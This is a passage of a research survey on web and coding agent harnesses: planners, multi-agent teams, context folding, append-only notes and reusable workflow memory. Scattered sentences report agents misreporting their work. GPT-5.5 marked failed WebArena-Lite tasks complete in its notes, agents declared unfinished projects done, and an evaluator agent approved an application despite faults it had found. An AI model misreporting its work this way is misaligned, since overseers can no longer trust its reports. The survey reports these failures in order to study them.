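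None of these studies tested a leading model from late 2026 with and without a separate planner. The strongest model in a controlled comparison was Gemini 2.5 Pro, which gained nine points by tracking its own subgoals. A single plan written in advance is unlikely to help a strong current model much, because such models can already write good plans. On Odysseys, GPT-5.4 sometimes listed the right pages to visit and then stopped after a few steps. A check for unfinished subgoals might have fixed that, but a better plan would not have.

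## Anthropic's advice to builders: simple loops, written progress and teams of agents

A separate planner is one way to add structure to an agent. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published advice on the broader range of designs since December 2024. It began by telling developers to build the simplest system that works, and by November 2026 it was describing a team of 1,000 agents. Anthropic is reporting on its own products, and most of its examples come from coding and research, so its advice needs checking against outside tests and results on websites.

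### Fixed workflows and agents that direct themselves

Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, from December 2024, distinguishes workflows, in which code sets the order of model calls in advance, from agents, in which the model decides what to do next. The guide describes five kinds of workflow.

| Workflow | How it works | One of Anthropic's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt chaining | Each model call works on the previous call's output, and code can check the result in between. | Write an outline, check it against criteria, then write the document. |
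| Routing | A first call sorts the request and sends it to a specialised process. | Send refund requests and technical questions to different prompts. |
| Parallelization | Several calls work at once, either on separate parts or on the same question. | Have several prompts look for security flaws in the same code. |
| Orchestrator and workers | A lead model decides on the subtasks and hands them out. | Change several files in a program when the developer can't predict which ones. |
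| Evaluator and optimizer | One call writes, another criticises, and the cycle repeats. | Improve a literary translation. |

Agent-E, with its planner and browser agent, is an orchestrator with one worker at a time.

A workflow suits a task whose steps the developer can predict. The developer can't predict every step of a hotel booking on an unfamiliar site, because a cookie banner or a new kind of calendar may appear at any point. The guide recommends agents for open-ended tasks like this, but warns that they cost more and that their errors can compound. Its main rule is to add complexity "only when it demonstrably improves outcomes".

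The guide bases this rule on work with dozens of teams and gives no measurements. Studies of web agents support it fairly well. AgentOccam gained most from a simpler set of actions, and in Hajimiri and colleagues' tests, letting the agent take a few extra steps worked as well as having it learn from past runs.

The guide also recommends designing an agent's tools as carefully as interfaces for people. Anthropic's coding agent made mistakes with relative file paths after it moved to another folder. The mistakes stopped when the developers changed the tool to require full paths. Han's combined typing action is the same kind of fix.

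### A lead agent with parallel searchers

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system*, from June 2025, describes a more elaborate design. A lead agent plans the research and starts several subagents that search in parallel, each with its own context window. They report to the lead agent, which decides whether to search further. A separate agent then adds the citations.

The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4 with Sonnet 4 subagents outperformed Opus 4 alone by 90.2% in Anthropic's internal tests. This gain is relative, so the score could have risen from 10% to 19% or from 50% to 95%. One task was to find the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500. The team of agents divided up the companies and found the answers, while the single agent searched for them one after another and failed.

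The team used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat. A single agent uses about four times as many as a chat, so the team used nearly four times as many as one agent. Anthropic found that token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online. The 90.2% gain may therefore come largely from reading more. Anthropic argues that separate context windows let a team use more tokens than one agent could, but the comparison doesn't show how a single agent would have done with the same number of tokens.

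Early versions also wasted effort, sometimes starting 50 subagents for a simple question. Anthropic added guidelines to the lead agent's prompt, such as one agent for a simple fact and two to four for a comparison. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2*, from November 2026, warns that this model may still start more subagents than a task needs.

The baseball trip from Odysseys shows which web tasks might suit this design. One agent would have to choose all 30 dates, because each date depends on where the traveller was the night before. Subagents could then search for the 30 hotels and restaurants separately.

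### Written progress

A long coding project can fill many context windows, and each new session starts with no memory of the last. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents*, from November 2025, describes two common failures. Some agents tried to build a whole application at once and ran out of context with a feature half finished. In other projects, an agent in a later session found a lot of working code and declared the job done.

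Anthropic's remedy is to keep the state of the project in files. In the first session, an initializer agent turns the user's request into a detailed list of features, all marked as failing, and sets up a progress file and a script that starts the application. AI Engineer (2026), in its notes on a talk by Anthropic staff, gives a copy of the chat program Slack as an example of such a request. Each later session follows a routine:

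1. Read the progress file, the feature list and the history of changes.
2. Start the application and test that its basic functions still work.
3. Choose the most important unfinished feature.
4. Build that feature, test it as a user would, and only then mark it as passing.
5. Save the work with a description and update the progress file.

The progress file should also record what didn't work. In its advice on scientific computing, Anthropic gives the example of an agent that tried one method for solving a set of equations, found it unsuitable and noted why it switched to another. Without such notes, the agent tries the same failed approaches again in later sessions. A web agent might similarly record that a site's calendar doesn't accept typed dates.

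Such files could help with the empty documents that Opus 4.6 left on Odysseys. But notes can be wrong, and GPT-5.5 sometimes recorded failed WebArena-Lite tasks as complete in its notes. The test at the start of each session guards against this by checking the application itself. A web agent has even more reason to check, since a basket can expire or a room can sell out between sessions.

Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* goes further and describes a design that stores every event in a log outside the context window. If the harness crashes, a new one can read the log and continue from the last event. The agent can also reread earlier events to recover details that would be permanently lost if the harness kept only a summary that omitted them.

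### The case for a single agent

Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, published the opposite advice in June 2025. In *Don't Build Multi-Agents*, Walden Yan argues that every action contains unstated decisions, and that agents with only part of the context make decisions that conflict. Yan imagines two subagents building a copy of the game Flappy Bird, where one makes a background that looks like Super Mario and the other makes a bird that doesn't match it. Yan recommends a single agent that keeps the whole history, with summaries if it grows too long. Subagents on a travel site could easily conflict in the same way if one chose a flight that lands on 15 May while another booked a hotel from the 14th.

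Anthropic's own experiments have since provided strong evidence for Yan's concern about partial context. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), groups of four agents discussed and voted on a choice between two options, such as two candidates for a job. All four agents were given facts that favoured the wrong option, while the facts that favoured the right one were divided among them. Groups using Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly in about 85% of 400 episodes, and groups using the other models did so in 17% to 36%. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. The researchers designed these cases to mislead the group, so the gap between a team and a single agent would probably be smaller on an ordinary task.

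Another of these experiments tested how an agent handles unreliable reports. A listener agent made decisions, such as which route to take, using reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5's accuracy stayed near 85%, while the Sonnet models' fell to 62%. The listener could detect a lie because the scouts' reports overlapped. Agent-E's planner lacks this protection because it receives only one summary of each subtask.

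In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) examined records from several popular multi-agent systems, mostly on coding and mathematics tasks. They identified 14 types of failure in three groups:

| Group | Approximate share of failures | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| System design | Just over 40% | Ignoring a requirement, repeating steps, not knowing when to stop |
| Coordination between agents | About a third | Withholding information, ignoring another agent's input |
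| Checking the result | Between a fifth and a quarter | Stopping too early, checking incompletely or wrongly |

Many of the design failures also affect single agents. GPT-5.5, running alone on WebArena-Lite, repeated actions and got stuck in scrolling loops. The counts therefore don't show that one agent would have done better on the same tasks.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, by Yubin Kim and colleagues (December 2025), compares a single agent with four team designs, using models from three developers and giving every design the same tools and token budget. The results depended heavily on the task.

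| Task | Change in score relative to a single agent |
|---|---|
| Financial analysis, which divides into separate parts | 80.9% better with a lead agent |
| Finding facts in a collection of web documents | 9.2% better when the agents talk to each other directly, 0.2% better with a lead agent |
| Planning how to craft items in a Minecraft-style game | 39% to 70% worse with every team design |

In the crafting game, each action changes the materials available for the next, which leaves little for other agents to do in parallel. Messages between agents also take up tokens that a single agent could use for the task. Filling in a booking form is more like the crafting game than like the financial analysis. The document search involves no forms or buttons, so it is less like a web agent's work than it may sound.

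Adding agents also tended to help little or do harm once a single agent scored above about 45%. If this pattern holds, teams will become less useful on any given task as models improve. However, the models tested were from 2025, and Mythos 5's result in the voting experiment suggests that newer models may lose less when they have to share information.

### From a few subagents to a thousand

The largest team of agents in Anthropic's published advice worked on mathematics. In September 2026, Claude agents produced the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The proof required 29,500 intermediate theorems, according to Anthropic. Early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project's state. They succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform made by DAPLab. It links all the mathematical statements in a single tree (DAPLab, 2026), which agents could use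 to find the statements that still needed a proof.

*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a second run in November without the platform or a researcher's guidance. One lead agent assigned work to 999 helpers. Each agent had its own isolated computer and its own copy of the project files, and the agents used a shared database to claim tasks, exchange notes and record finished work.

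| | September 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | Dozens | 1,000 |
| Coordination | Prove2Me and a researcher | A lead agent and a shared database |
| Time | 11 days | 28.7 hours |
| Output tokens | About 6 billion | About 2 billion |
| Length of proof | 13 million lines | About 1.9 million lines |

These savings can't all be attributed to the larger team, which also ran on a newer model and started with 47 proved lemmas from the first run, a list of 60 statements to prove and a one-sentence sketch of the route. Measuring the effect of team size would require a comparison with a smaller team under the same conditions. The harness also sent the lead agent 19 reminders of the remaining time, each encouraging it to keep going.

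Mathematical proof is unusually suitable for a large team. The proof language, Lean, checks every step, so it catches any faulty proof a helper submits. Websites rarely provide a comparable check. Agents that share a user's account could also interfere with each other, for example by changing the same shopping basket.

Anthropic's August experiments had more mixed results for large teams. In one, 45 agents searched 15 software projects for security flaws and shared their findings on a forum. The team found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, while independent agents found 21 using 6.5 million. But the independent agents were restricted to the core code, where the two methods found a similar number of flaws per token. Only 12 flaws appeared in both sets, so much of the team's advantage probably came from being free to choose where to look.

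Teams struggled more when their work overlapped. Anthropic had groups of 10 to 80 agents build a text-based fantasy game over 12 hours. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 agents proposed hundreds of changes that were never added to the shared program. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents got most of their changes accepted, but mainly by avoiding files that other agents were working on. Only Sonnet 5 agents shared files and still got most of their changes accepted. All the games were bad, and putting one agent in charge as "CEO" made little difference.

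A hierarchy did help in the coding work that *Scale Agents with Planners and Workers for Week-Long Coding* describes. Twenty equal agents accomplished only as much as two or three, because they kept waiting for each other to release locks on shared files. Without locks, they avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe edits. Separate planners and workers made better progress. A lead agent may therefore help most when agents would otherwise block each other or avoid the hard parts.

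### Removing parts as models improve

In March 2026, an engineer at Anthropic described a harness in which three agents build web applications. A planner expands a short request into a full specification, a generator writes the program, and an evaluator opens the result in a browser and clicks through it as a user would. The engineer asked both the harness and a single agent, each running on Opus 4.5, for a program for making retro video games. The single agent's game did not respond to any input. The harness's game was playable, though one level had a wall too high to jump over. The harness cost more than 20 times as much. The comparison covered one task, and the engineer judged the results personally.

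The evaluator is in effect a web agent that checks another agent's work. At first it found real faults but then reasoned that the application should be approved anyway. The engineer had to revise its instructions several times, but this was much easier than making the generator critical of its own work. For the same reason, a separate checker might reduce unreported failures on websites, though it would require extra model calls.

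The engineer then tried to simplify the harness. Removing many parts at once made the results worse, and the engineer couldn't tell which parts had mattered, so the engineer began removing them one at a time. Newer models had made some parts unnecessary.

| Part of the harness | Reason for adding it | What happened with newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Restarting with an empty context window | Sonnet 4.5 finished early when it seemed close to its context limit. | Opus 4.5 didn't need it. |
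| Building one feature at a time | Earlier models lost coherence on long builds. | Opus 4.6 worked for over two hours without it. |
| Planner | Without it, the generator built fewer features. | It still helped Opus 4.6. |
| Evaluator | Agents praised their own mediocre work. | With Opus 4.6, it helped only on the harder parts, and the engineer moved it to the end of the build. |

The evaluator still found important faults in a music program that Opus 4.6 built. For example, the record button switched on and off, but the program never captured any sound.

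Instructions can become outdated too. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models*, from July 2026, explains that earlier models sometimes needed repeated instructions, while simple tool descriptions are enough for newer ones. But a new model can also need new instructions. Anthropic warns that Fable 5.2 sometimes stops before a long task is done, particularly at lower effort settings, and suggests adding a request to finish the work. GPT-5.4 had a similar problem on Odysseys.

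Some outside evidence suggests that elaborate harnesses still help strong models. Google DeepMind's AI Co-Mathematician, which combines parallel agents with reviewers, scored 48% on a set of very hard mathematics problems, compared with 19% for its base model. AI Beat's *The Proof That Needed a Handoff* attributes nearly all of the difference to the harness. But such a system also uses more computation, so, as with Anthropic's 90.2%, some of the gain may come from the extra computation rather than the design.

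The harness still makes a large difference to how well recent models perform on websites. Gemini 3.1 Pro did far better on WebArena-Pro with OpenCode than with a basic browser harness. That gain came from better tools, such as a terminal, and didn't require a team of agents. Better tools may also stay useful longer than a planner, because a stronger model may be able to plan for itself but still can't choose from a dropdown menu that is missing from its screenshot.

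## AgentFold: keeping a usable record during one long task

The harness has to resend the record of a task at every step, and a full record soon becomes expensive. In *AMBER*, Savadikar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that a complete record of a WebArena-Lite task reached about 90,000 tokens by step 30. Context management means deciding what stays in the context window. A harness can drop old pages, summarise them or store them elsewhere. This choice affects accuracy as well as cost, because the record also contains the agent's past mistakes.

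### How past errors affect later steps

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) tested models on a task that required no planning or outside knowledge. The model received a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a number between −99 and 99. On every turn it received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. If the total was 57 and the next word was worth −64, the correct reply was −7.

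All but the smallest models got the first turn right almost every time. Yet the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake when it answered without written reasoning. The models were almost perfect at looking up numbers alone or adding pairs of numbers alone, but they struggled to do both while keeping a running total.

Some of this decline comes from errors compounding, but the error rate also rose during the task. Sinha and colleagues found this by scoring each turn separately, counting it as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong.

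To find out why, they replaced the model's earlier replies with invented ones that contained a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. With a fully correct history, the smaller models were still less accurate than at the start, so length alone explains some of the decline. Very large models such as Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were almost perfect with a correct history, but they also became less accurate as the share of errors rose. One possible explanation is that language models learn to continue a text in the most likely way, and a series of wrong answers makes another wrong answer most likely. Because the researchers inserted the errors themselves, this experiment shows that earlier errors can cause later ones, whereas the traces in *The Deterministic Horizon* showed only that errors tend to follow errors.

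The Qwen3 "thinking" models, which learn through trial and error to write out their reasoning before they answer, did not show the effect. Their accuracy at turn 100 held steady even when every earlier answer was wrong, possibly because their reasoning did not refer back to those answers. Thinking also let models do much more in a single reply. GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers at once with at least 80% accuracy, and Claude 4 Sonnet could add up 432.

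Other remedies worked less well. Prompting Gemma 3 models to reason step by step did not remove the effect. Asking them to recheck the total on every turn helped at first, but the checks filled the context window sooner. Showing the model only its most recent turns helped, because a running total depends only on the last answer. A web agent can't discard earlier steps as freely, because a booking may depend on a price it saw forty steps earlier.

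Sinha and colleagues also looked for this pattern in annotated failures from more realistic tests. They estimate that about 33% of failures on WebShop, a simulated online shop, and 48% on ALFWorld, a text-based household game, resemble it. These estimates are rough because they rely on descriptions of agents repeating earlier mistakes, which don't prove that the record caused the repetition. The effect may be weaker in the many current web agents that use thinking models, but the researchers did not test this on websites.

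### How AgentFold condenses its record

*AgentFold* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent from Alibaba that edits its own record at every step. The agent answers difficult questions by searching the web and reading pages. It does not fill in forms or change anything on a site, and the tests used to evaluate it do not require it to.

At each step, the model receives the question, a list of its tools, short notes on earlier steps, and the latest step in full. It then writes a reply in four parts:

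1. It thinks through what it has learned and what to do next.
2. It gives a folding instruction, which consists of a range of steps and a note to replace them.
3. It briefly explains its next action.
4. It calls a tool or gives the final answer.

The harness updates the notes and runs the tool. The explanation, the tool call and the result then become the new latest step, and the harness discards the thinking. The model therefore receives each page in full only once, right after opening it, and has to write down anything it may need later.

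At step t, the fold covers steps k to t − 1. If k = t − 1, it condenses only the latest step into its own note, which Ye and colleagues call granular condensation. If k is smaller, a single note replaces the latest step and some older notes, which they call deep consolidation. This suits a line of inquiry that the agent has finished or abandoned.

The AgentFold paper contrasts its method with an agent that rewrites its whole summary at every step. Suppose each rewrite has a 1% chance of losing a particular detail. The chance that a detail from step 1 survives 100 rewrites is then 0.99^100, or about 37%, and after 500 rewrites it is below 1%. The 1% is an assumption, but the calculation shows the advantage of leaving a good note unchanged.

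Ye and colleagues found that even the most advanced models could not reliably produce the four-part reply from instructions alone. They therefore used strong open models to generate example runs, and discarded steps in the wrong format and runs with too many environment errors. They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, a 30-billion-parameter model, to imitate the rest. The filters they describe do not check whether the notes were accurate.

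### Ten steps of a real run

In one published run, the agent had to identify a specialty food shop with branches in California and Mexico. The Californian branch was inside a market that had held a Thanksgiving flower-arranging class. One Mexican branch was a 7.8-kilometre walk from a particular McDonald's in Mexico City. The table shows the record before and after the agent folded steps 6 to 8, counting from 0.

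| Step | What the agent did | Record before the fold | Record after the fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Found that Northgate Market had held the class | Own note | Unchanged |
| 1–2 | Looked for a Mexican branch on Northgate's sites and found none | One shared note | Unchanged |
| 3 | Searched for other markets and for shops in both countries | Own note | Unchanged |
| 4 | Listed ten food shops near the McDonald's | Own note | Unchanged |
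| 5 | Confirmed the address of the McDonald's | Own note | Unchanged |
| 6 | Looked for its coordinates on the company's site | Own note | Merged |
| 7 | Searched again and came across a shop called Bazaar del Mundo | Own note | Merged |
| 8 | Looked for the coordinates in a business directory | Full record | Merged |
| 9 | Searched for the coordinates and the shop | Not yet taken | Full record |

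The record shrank from eight entries to seven even though the run was one step longer. The merged note usefully recorded that the coordinates were still unknown and that Bazaar del Mundo was a candidate the agent had not yet checked.

A later fold was worse. The agent kept looking for the coordinates until step 16, then replaced everything from step 6 onwards with a single note about the failed search. The note left out that, in step 10, the agent had visited Bazaar del Mundo's website and found one Californian location and no mention of Mexico. In the same reply, the agent named the shop as a candidate and searched for a Mexican branch, and the following steps continued without the evidence against the shop.

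### AgentFold's results

AgentFold answered 36.2% of the questions on the fact-finding test BrowseComp. DeepSeek-V3.1, with more than 20 times as many parameters, scored 30.0%, and OpenAI's Deep Research scored 51.5%. AgentFold's score was strong for a small open model in October 2025, but less than a year later, *TRAVERSE* (Ma, Aster and colleagues, 2026) listed scores of 61.0% for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a general-purpose model of similar size, and 90.8% for Claude Opus 5.

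The smaller context is easier to attribute to the design. After 100 steps, AgentFold's context averaged about 7,000 tokens, 92% less than that of an agent that kept everything. AgentFold also continued to improve when Ye and colleagues raised the limit to 256 steps, while GLM-4.5, a larger model that kept its full record, stopped improving after 64.

Ye and colleagues did not compare the same model's success with and without folding. The 36.2% therefore combines the effects of a shorter record and of training on thousands of well-formed steps, and the comparison with GLM-4.5 is between two different models.

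### Traverse: the agent decides when to reset

AgentFold has to edit its record at every step, even when no edit is needed. Traverse, the agent that Ma and colleagues built in September 2026, lets its record grow until it decides that its search has stalled or its context has become cluttered. It then calls a tool named Seal Memory and writes a summary from a template. The harness clears the context, and the agent continues with only the question and the summary. It can use a second tool to retrieve more detail from the stored memory. After every tool call, the harness reports how many tokens and turns remain.

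Traverse also has a way to catch mistakes carried forward in a summary. Before searching, the agent lists the criteria a correct answer must meet. Once it has an answer, it checks each criterion with new searches and resumes the search if the answer fails.

Ma and colleagues compared the agent's own resets with automatic ones on 185 BrowseComp questions. The automatic version summarised the record when the context window was 90% full. The agent answered 65.2% of the questions with its own resets and 55.0% with automatic ones. In runs with at least one reset, the first typically came after 67 turns when the agent chose the timing and after 217 when resets were automatic.

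The agent that chose its own moment also searched for longer, averaging 218 turns compared with 112. Some of the ten-point gain may therefore come from extra searching. The method still deserves some credit for those extra turns, because a clean record gives the agent more room to try another approach.

Learning when to reset was difficult. Ma and colleagues first trained the model on example runs, and it scored 60.4%. They then trained it by trial and error, rewarding every part of a run whenever the final answer was correct. The score fell to 51.7%, and the agent almost stopped using resets and ran out of space. The likely reason is that runs often succeed because a reset clears away a misleading search, and this method rewarded that search too. Rewarding only the part after the last reset raised the score to 65.2%.

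These tests, like AgentFold's, involve searching for answers. If a search agent forgets that it has read a page, it can read the page again with little harm. But an agent that operates pages may repeat an action that has already taken effect. The replanning agent in PlanAhead did this when it repeatedly took 10% off the same price.

### AMBER: notes that the agent cannot delete

Savadikar and colleagues provide the most relevant evidence for web agents, because their agents clicked and typed on WebArena-Lite's sites, excluding GitLab for technical reasons. In October 2026 they compared three kinds of record, using the same models and similar training: the agent's past reasoning and actions, a single memory that the agent rewrote at every step, and AMBER, a list of notes that could only grow.

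At each step, AMBER's model receives the task, the current page and all of its notes. It chooses an action and then writes a note before it sees the result. The harness adds this note to the end of the list. The model cannot change or remove notes later, so it has to learn what is worth writing down but not what to keep.

The table gives the average success rate over five runs, the share of tasks the agent solved in all five, and the length of the model's input at step 30. The models are the 9 and 27 billion parameter versions of Qwen 3.5.

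| Record | Success, 9B | Success, 27B | Solved in all five runs, 9B | Solved in all five runs, 27B | Tokens at step 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past reasoning and actions | 28.4% | 44.6% | 15.7% | 30.7% | 9,000 |
| Rewritten memory | 32.8% | 46.8% | 15.7% | 32.3% | 4,000 |
| AMBER | 36.9% | 48.8% | 20.5% | 35.4% | 7,400 |
| Complete record, untrained model | 34.2% | 45.4% | Not reported | Not reported | 90,000 |

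With the smaller model, AMBER's four-point lead over the rewritten memory is fairly convincing, but its two-point lead with the larger model is smaller than the variation between runs. Better training examples raised the smaller model's score with a rewritten memory to 35.6%, close to AMBER's. Rewriting can therefore work, but it seems harder to learn.

The last row shows that the small model did better with the complete record and no training than it did after training with either of the other two kinds of record. The results suggest that notes can be about as good as the complete record with less than a tenth of the input. They don't show that notes are more accurate, because Savadikar and colleagues did not train a model with the complete record. The small model also needed training to use notes well. Without training, its success rate was 34.2% with the complete record but 21.8% when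 it had to rely on its own notes.

AMBER's list will also eventually become too long. The tests stopped at 30 steps, and Savadikar and colleagues acknowledge that much longer tasks may require some merging.

### Belief states: recording the present situation

A complete history can still leave the current state of a task unclear. An agent booking the Lisbon hotel might have set the dates, changed them by accident and set them again. Its record would then contain three entries for the dates, and the model would have to work out at every step which one applied.

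Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Memory*, have the agent maintain an explicit belief state, which is its current estimate of the situation together with what remains to be done. For the hotel booking, it might contain:

- **Present situation:** the dates are 14 to 16 May, as shown on the results page; the price limit is €150; the cancellation filter is off.
- **Still to find out:** whether the €138 room is refundable.
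- **Still to do:** turn on the filter and book a room.

Each entry about the situation includes a confidence level and, where possible, the evidence for it. After every action, the agent drafts an update. A separate model call checks the draft for contradictions within it and with what the agent just observed. The agent then revises the draft before storing it.

The system also checks whether the agent is stuck. It calculates a score over the most recent steps:

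health = 1 − P × max(S, R)

P is the share of open items that have stayed open throughout, S is the share of steps without progress, and R measures how often the same situation has recurred. The system calculates P separately for things to find out and things to do, and uses whichever gives the lower score. If every item has stayed open and four of the last five steps made no progress, the score is at most 0.2. When the score falls too low, the system restricts the next action, for example by ruling out an action that just had no effect.

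None of the four tests uses websites. The table shows the results with the model Qwen3.7-Plus, in percent.

| Test | Complete record | Best other method | Belief states | Belief states without the contradiction check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, the household game | 62.7 | 72.4 | 88.8 | 73.9 |
| LOCA-Bench, tasks in environments with long descriptions | 43.6 | 52.6 | 56.4 | 44.6 |
| Finding software faults | 24.3 | 28.2 | 38.8 | 31.1 |
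| Clinical diagnosis | 38.9 | 41.9 | 45.0 | 44.5 |

Belief states also scored highest with the other two models, though the gains were often smaller. On ALFWorld, GLM-5.3 scored 97.0% with belief states and 93.3% with the complete record. On software faults, belief states used about five times as many tokens as the complete record, so some of the improvement may come from the additional computation.

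The comparison also shows that managing context can make results worse. On clinical diagnosis with GLM-5.3, all four of the other methods did worse than keeping everything. On LOCA-Bench, a method that kept only the history it predicted to be relevant scored 25 to 28 points lower than keeping the complete record. Models that handle long inputs well may lose more from a missing detail than they gain from a tidier record.

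### What a shortened record loses

A summary can leave out the detail that would later have revealed a mistake, or record a mistake as fact. If the hotel agent notes "free cancellation selected" after a click that did not register, the note will look as reliable as a true one. Once the original page has left the context window, the agent may be unable to trace the error to its cause.

Forgetting seems to matter more as tasks get longer. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) collected more than 3,100 runs on websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. As they lengthened the tasks, planning errors and memory problems, such as forgotten requirements, became the main causes of failure. A language model labelled the causes, and its labels agreed well with people's on a sample of 40 runs (kappa of 0.84).

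Savadikar and colleagues measured one kind of loss directly. When an agent tries an action that its harness does not support, it receives an error message. They checked how long the rewritten memory retained this information:

| Steps after the message was recorded | Runs that still retained it |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100.0% |
| 2 | 25.6% |
| 3 | 7.5% |
| 4 | 4.5% |
| 5 | 0.8% |

In one task, both agents tried to empty a text box with a "clear" command that did not exist, and both noted the error. AMBER's agent never used the command again. The other agent lost the note when its memory was rewritten, and used the command eight times in total. On average, agents with a rewritten memory repeated a rejected action 1.95 times, compared with 1.29 for AMBER. They repeated it six or more times in 15.4% of cases, compared with 3.3% for AMBER.

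Rewriting also removed facts that the agent needed for its answer. One task asked which reviewers of a product mentioned its resistance to fingerprints. The agent recorded Rachel's name, scrolled down and found T. Gannon, then rewrote its memory with only the second name and gave an incomplete answer. Savadikar and colleagues give several such examples but do not count how often this happens.

Errors in the record made models less accurate in the running-total experiment, but nothing in those histories marked the wrong answers as wrong. The notes in AMBER included the error message, so the two sets of findings are compatible. A good record probably keeps the correction and leaves out the failed attempts. AgentFold's merged notes come close to this, although no study here has tested the idea by itself.

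False notes are harder to measure. Savadikar and colleagues observed that models sometimes invented content in both kinds of memory, but they don't report how often. An agent that can only add notes can correct a false one later but can't remove it. In one AMBER run, the notes repeatedly listed a forum post as still needing an upvote, although the page showed that the agent had already upvoted it. The run succeeded anyway. The best indication of how much such errors matter comes from removing the contradiction check in Luo and colleagues' system. With Qwen3.7-Plus, this lowered performance by 15 points in the household game but by less than one point in clinical diagnosis.

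Another safeguard is to keep the original record outside the context window, as Anthropic's event log does. Li, Ming and colleagues (2026), in *ACM*, gave an agent one tool that summarises earlier steps and saves the full text to disk, and another that answers questions from the saved text. On BrowseComp-Plus, a version of BrowseComp, Qwen3.5-9B scored 57.0% with its complete record, about 61% with automatic summaries, 63.5% with the two tools, and 72.7% after training to use them. On coding tasks, its score rose less, from 48.9% with the complete record to 53.0% after training.

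ACM's agent also chose when to summarise, so these comparisons don't isolate the benefit of keeping the original text. The saved text helps only if the agent consults it, and an agent has no obvious reason to do so when the mistake in its summary is plausible.

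## Agent Workflow Memory: reusing what worked before

AgentFold and AMBER keep notes for only a single task, so when the next task begins, the agent has to find the site's search box and work out its calendar again. In *Agent Workflow Memory* (Wang, Mao and colleagues, 2024), an agent saves routines from successful runs and uses them in later tasks. Other systems store lessons from failures, routines that run by themselves, or maps of whole sites.

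### Extracting a routine

Agent Workflow Memory (AWM) looks for parts of a run that other tasks are likely to need. One of the paper's examples is the task "Buy dry cat food on Amazon and deliver to my address". AWM would handle it like this:

1. The agent completes the task, and the harness keeps the record of the run.
2. A language model picks out a part that is likely to recur, in this case searching for a product.
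3. The model replaces the specifics with variables, so "dry cat food" becomes {product-name}.
4. The harness adds the routine to the agent's prompt for later tasks on the same site.
5. If a later task is to buy a desk lamp, the agent follows the routine with "desk lamp" in place of the variable.

A routine consists of a short description and a series of steps. Each step gives the state of the page, the reason for acting and the action. The agent uses the routine as advice and still chooses every action itself.

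New routines can also build on earlier ones. On WebArena's map site, the agent first learned to find a place by name. When a later task asked for a place's zip code, the agent followed that routine and added the steps for reading the zip code, which gave it a second, longer routine.

AWM can learn in two ways. If people have supplied example runs for a website, the model extracts routines from all of them in advance, and the routines then stay fixed. Otherwise the agent starts with no routines and learns as it works. After each task, an LLM judge decides whether the run succeeded. If the judge approves the run, the model extracts routines from it before the next task.

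### The original gains

With GPT-4, AWM completed 35.5% of WebArena's tasks while learning as it worked. The best published agent without hand-written knowledge of the sites had completed 23.5% using both HTML and the accessibility tree, and it completed 15.0% when Wang, Mao and colleagues gave it only the tree, as in AWM. AWM also needed fewer steps per task, 5.9 instead of 7.9. On the map site, most of the improvement came within the first 40 tasks.

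On Mind2Web, the paper reports a 24.6% relative gain in the share of correct steps, from 36.2% to 45.1%, when the agent learned from supplied examples. The share of tasks with every step correct rose only from 2.0% to 4.8%.

The variables may matter less than the method suggests. Wang, Mao and colleagues also tried storing whole runs with their original details, after removing duplicates and invalid actions. This version completed 35.6% of the WebArena tasks, about as many as the version with extracted routines. But on Mind2Web, where the tasks are more varied, it got only 2.0% of tasks fully right, compared with 4.8% for the extracted routines.

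### Reflexion: lessons from failed attempts

AWM discards failed runs. *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier method that learns only from failures, and only for repeated attempts at the same task. After a failed attempt, a model writes a short reflection on what went wrong. The researchers then reset the environment, and the agent tries again with up to three of its latest reflections in its prompt.

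In one task from ALFWorld, a text-based household game, the agent had to examine a mug under a desk lamp. It picked up the mug from desk 1, then went to desk 2 and tried to use a lamp that was on desk 1. It reflected that it should have looked for the lamp first, and that the lamp was on desk 1. On the second attempt, it went to desk 1, took the mug and switched on the lamp. It was doubtful that the order had been the problem, since the agent again picked up the mug first, but the reflection did record the lamp's location, which the agent needed.

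Over repeated attempts, the agent solved 130 of 134 ALFWorld tasks. An agent that retried without reflections stopped improving after six or seven attempts.

The method did not help on WebShop, the simulated online shop. Shinn and colleagues tested it on 100 shopping requests and stopped after four attempts because the agent showed no sign of improving. Its reflections on failed searches weren't useful. A failed attempt in ALFWorld often reveals where an object is, but a failed product search may reveal only that one wording didn't work, so the agent has to come up with a very different one. Shinn and colleagues concluded that the method cannot solve tasks that require a lot of varied exploration.

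### ReasoningBank: successes and failures together

*ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan et al., 2025) combines the two ideas. After each task, an LLM judge labels the run a success or a failure. A model then writes up to three general lessons, which are strategies that worked if the run succeeded or mistakes to avoid if it failed. For example, if an agent booked a non-refundable hotel room by mistake, a useful lesson would be to check the rate's terms before booking. For each new task, the harness finds the most similar earlier task and adds its lessons to the prompt, so the agent can benefit from a failure without repeating the same task.

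The table shows success rates (%) on 684 WebArena tasks.

| Model | No memory | AWM | ReasoningBank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.5 | 44.1 | 48.8 |
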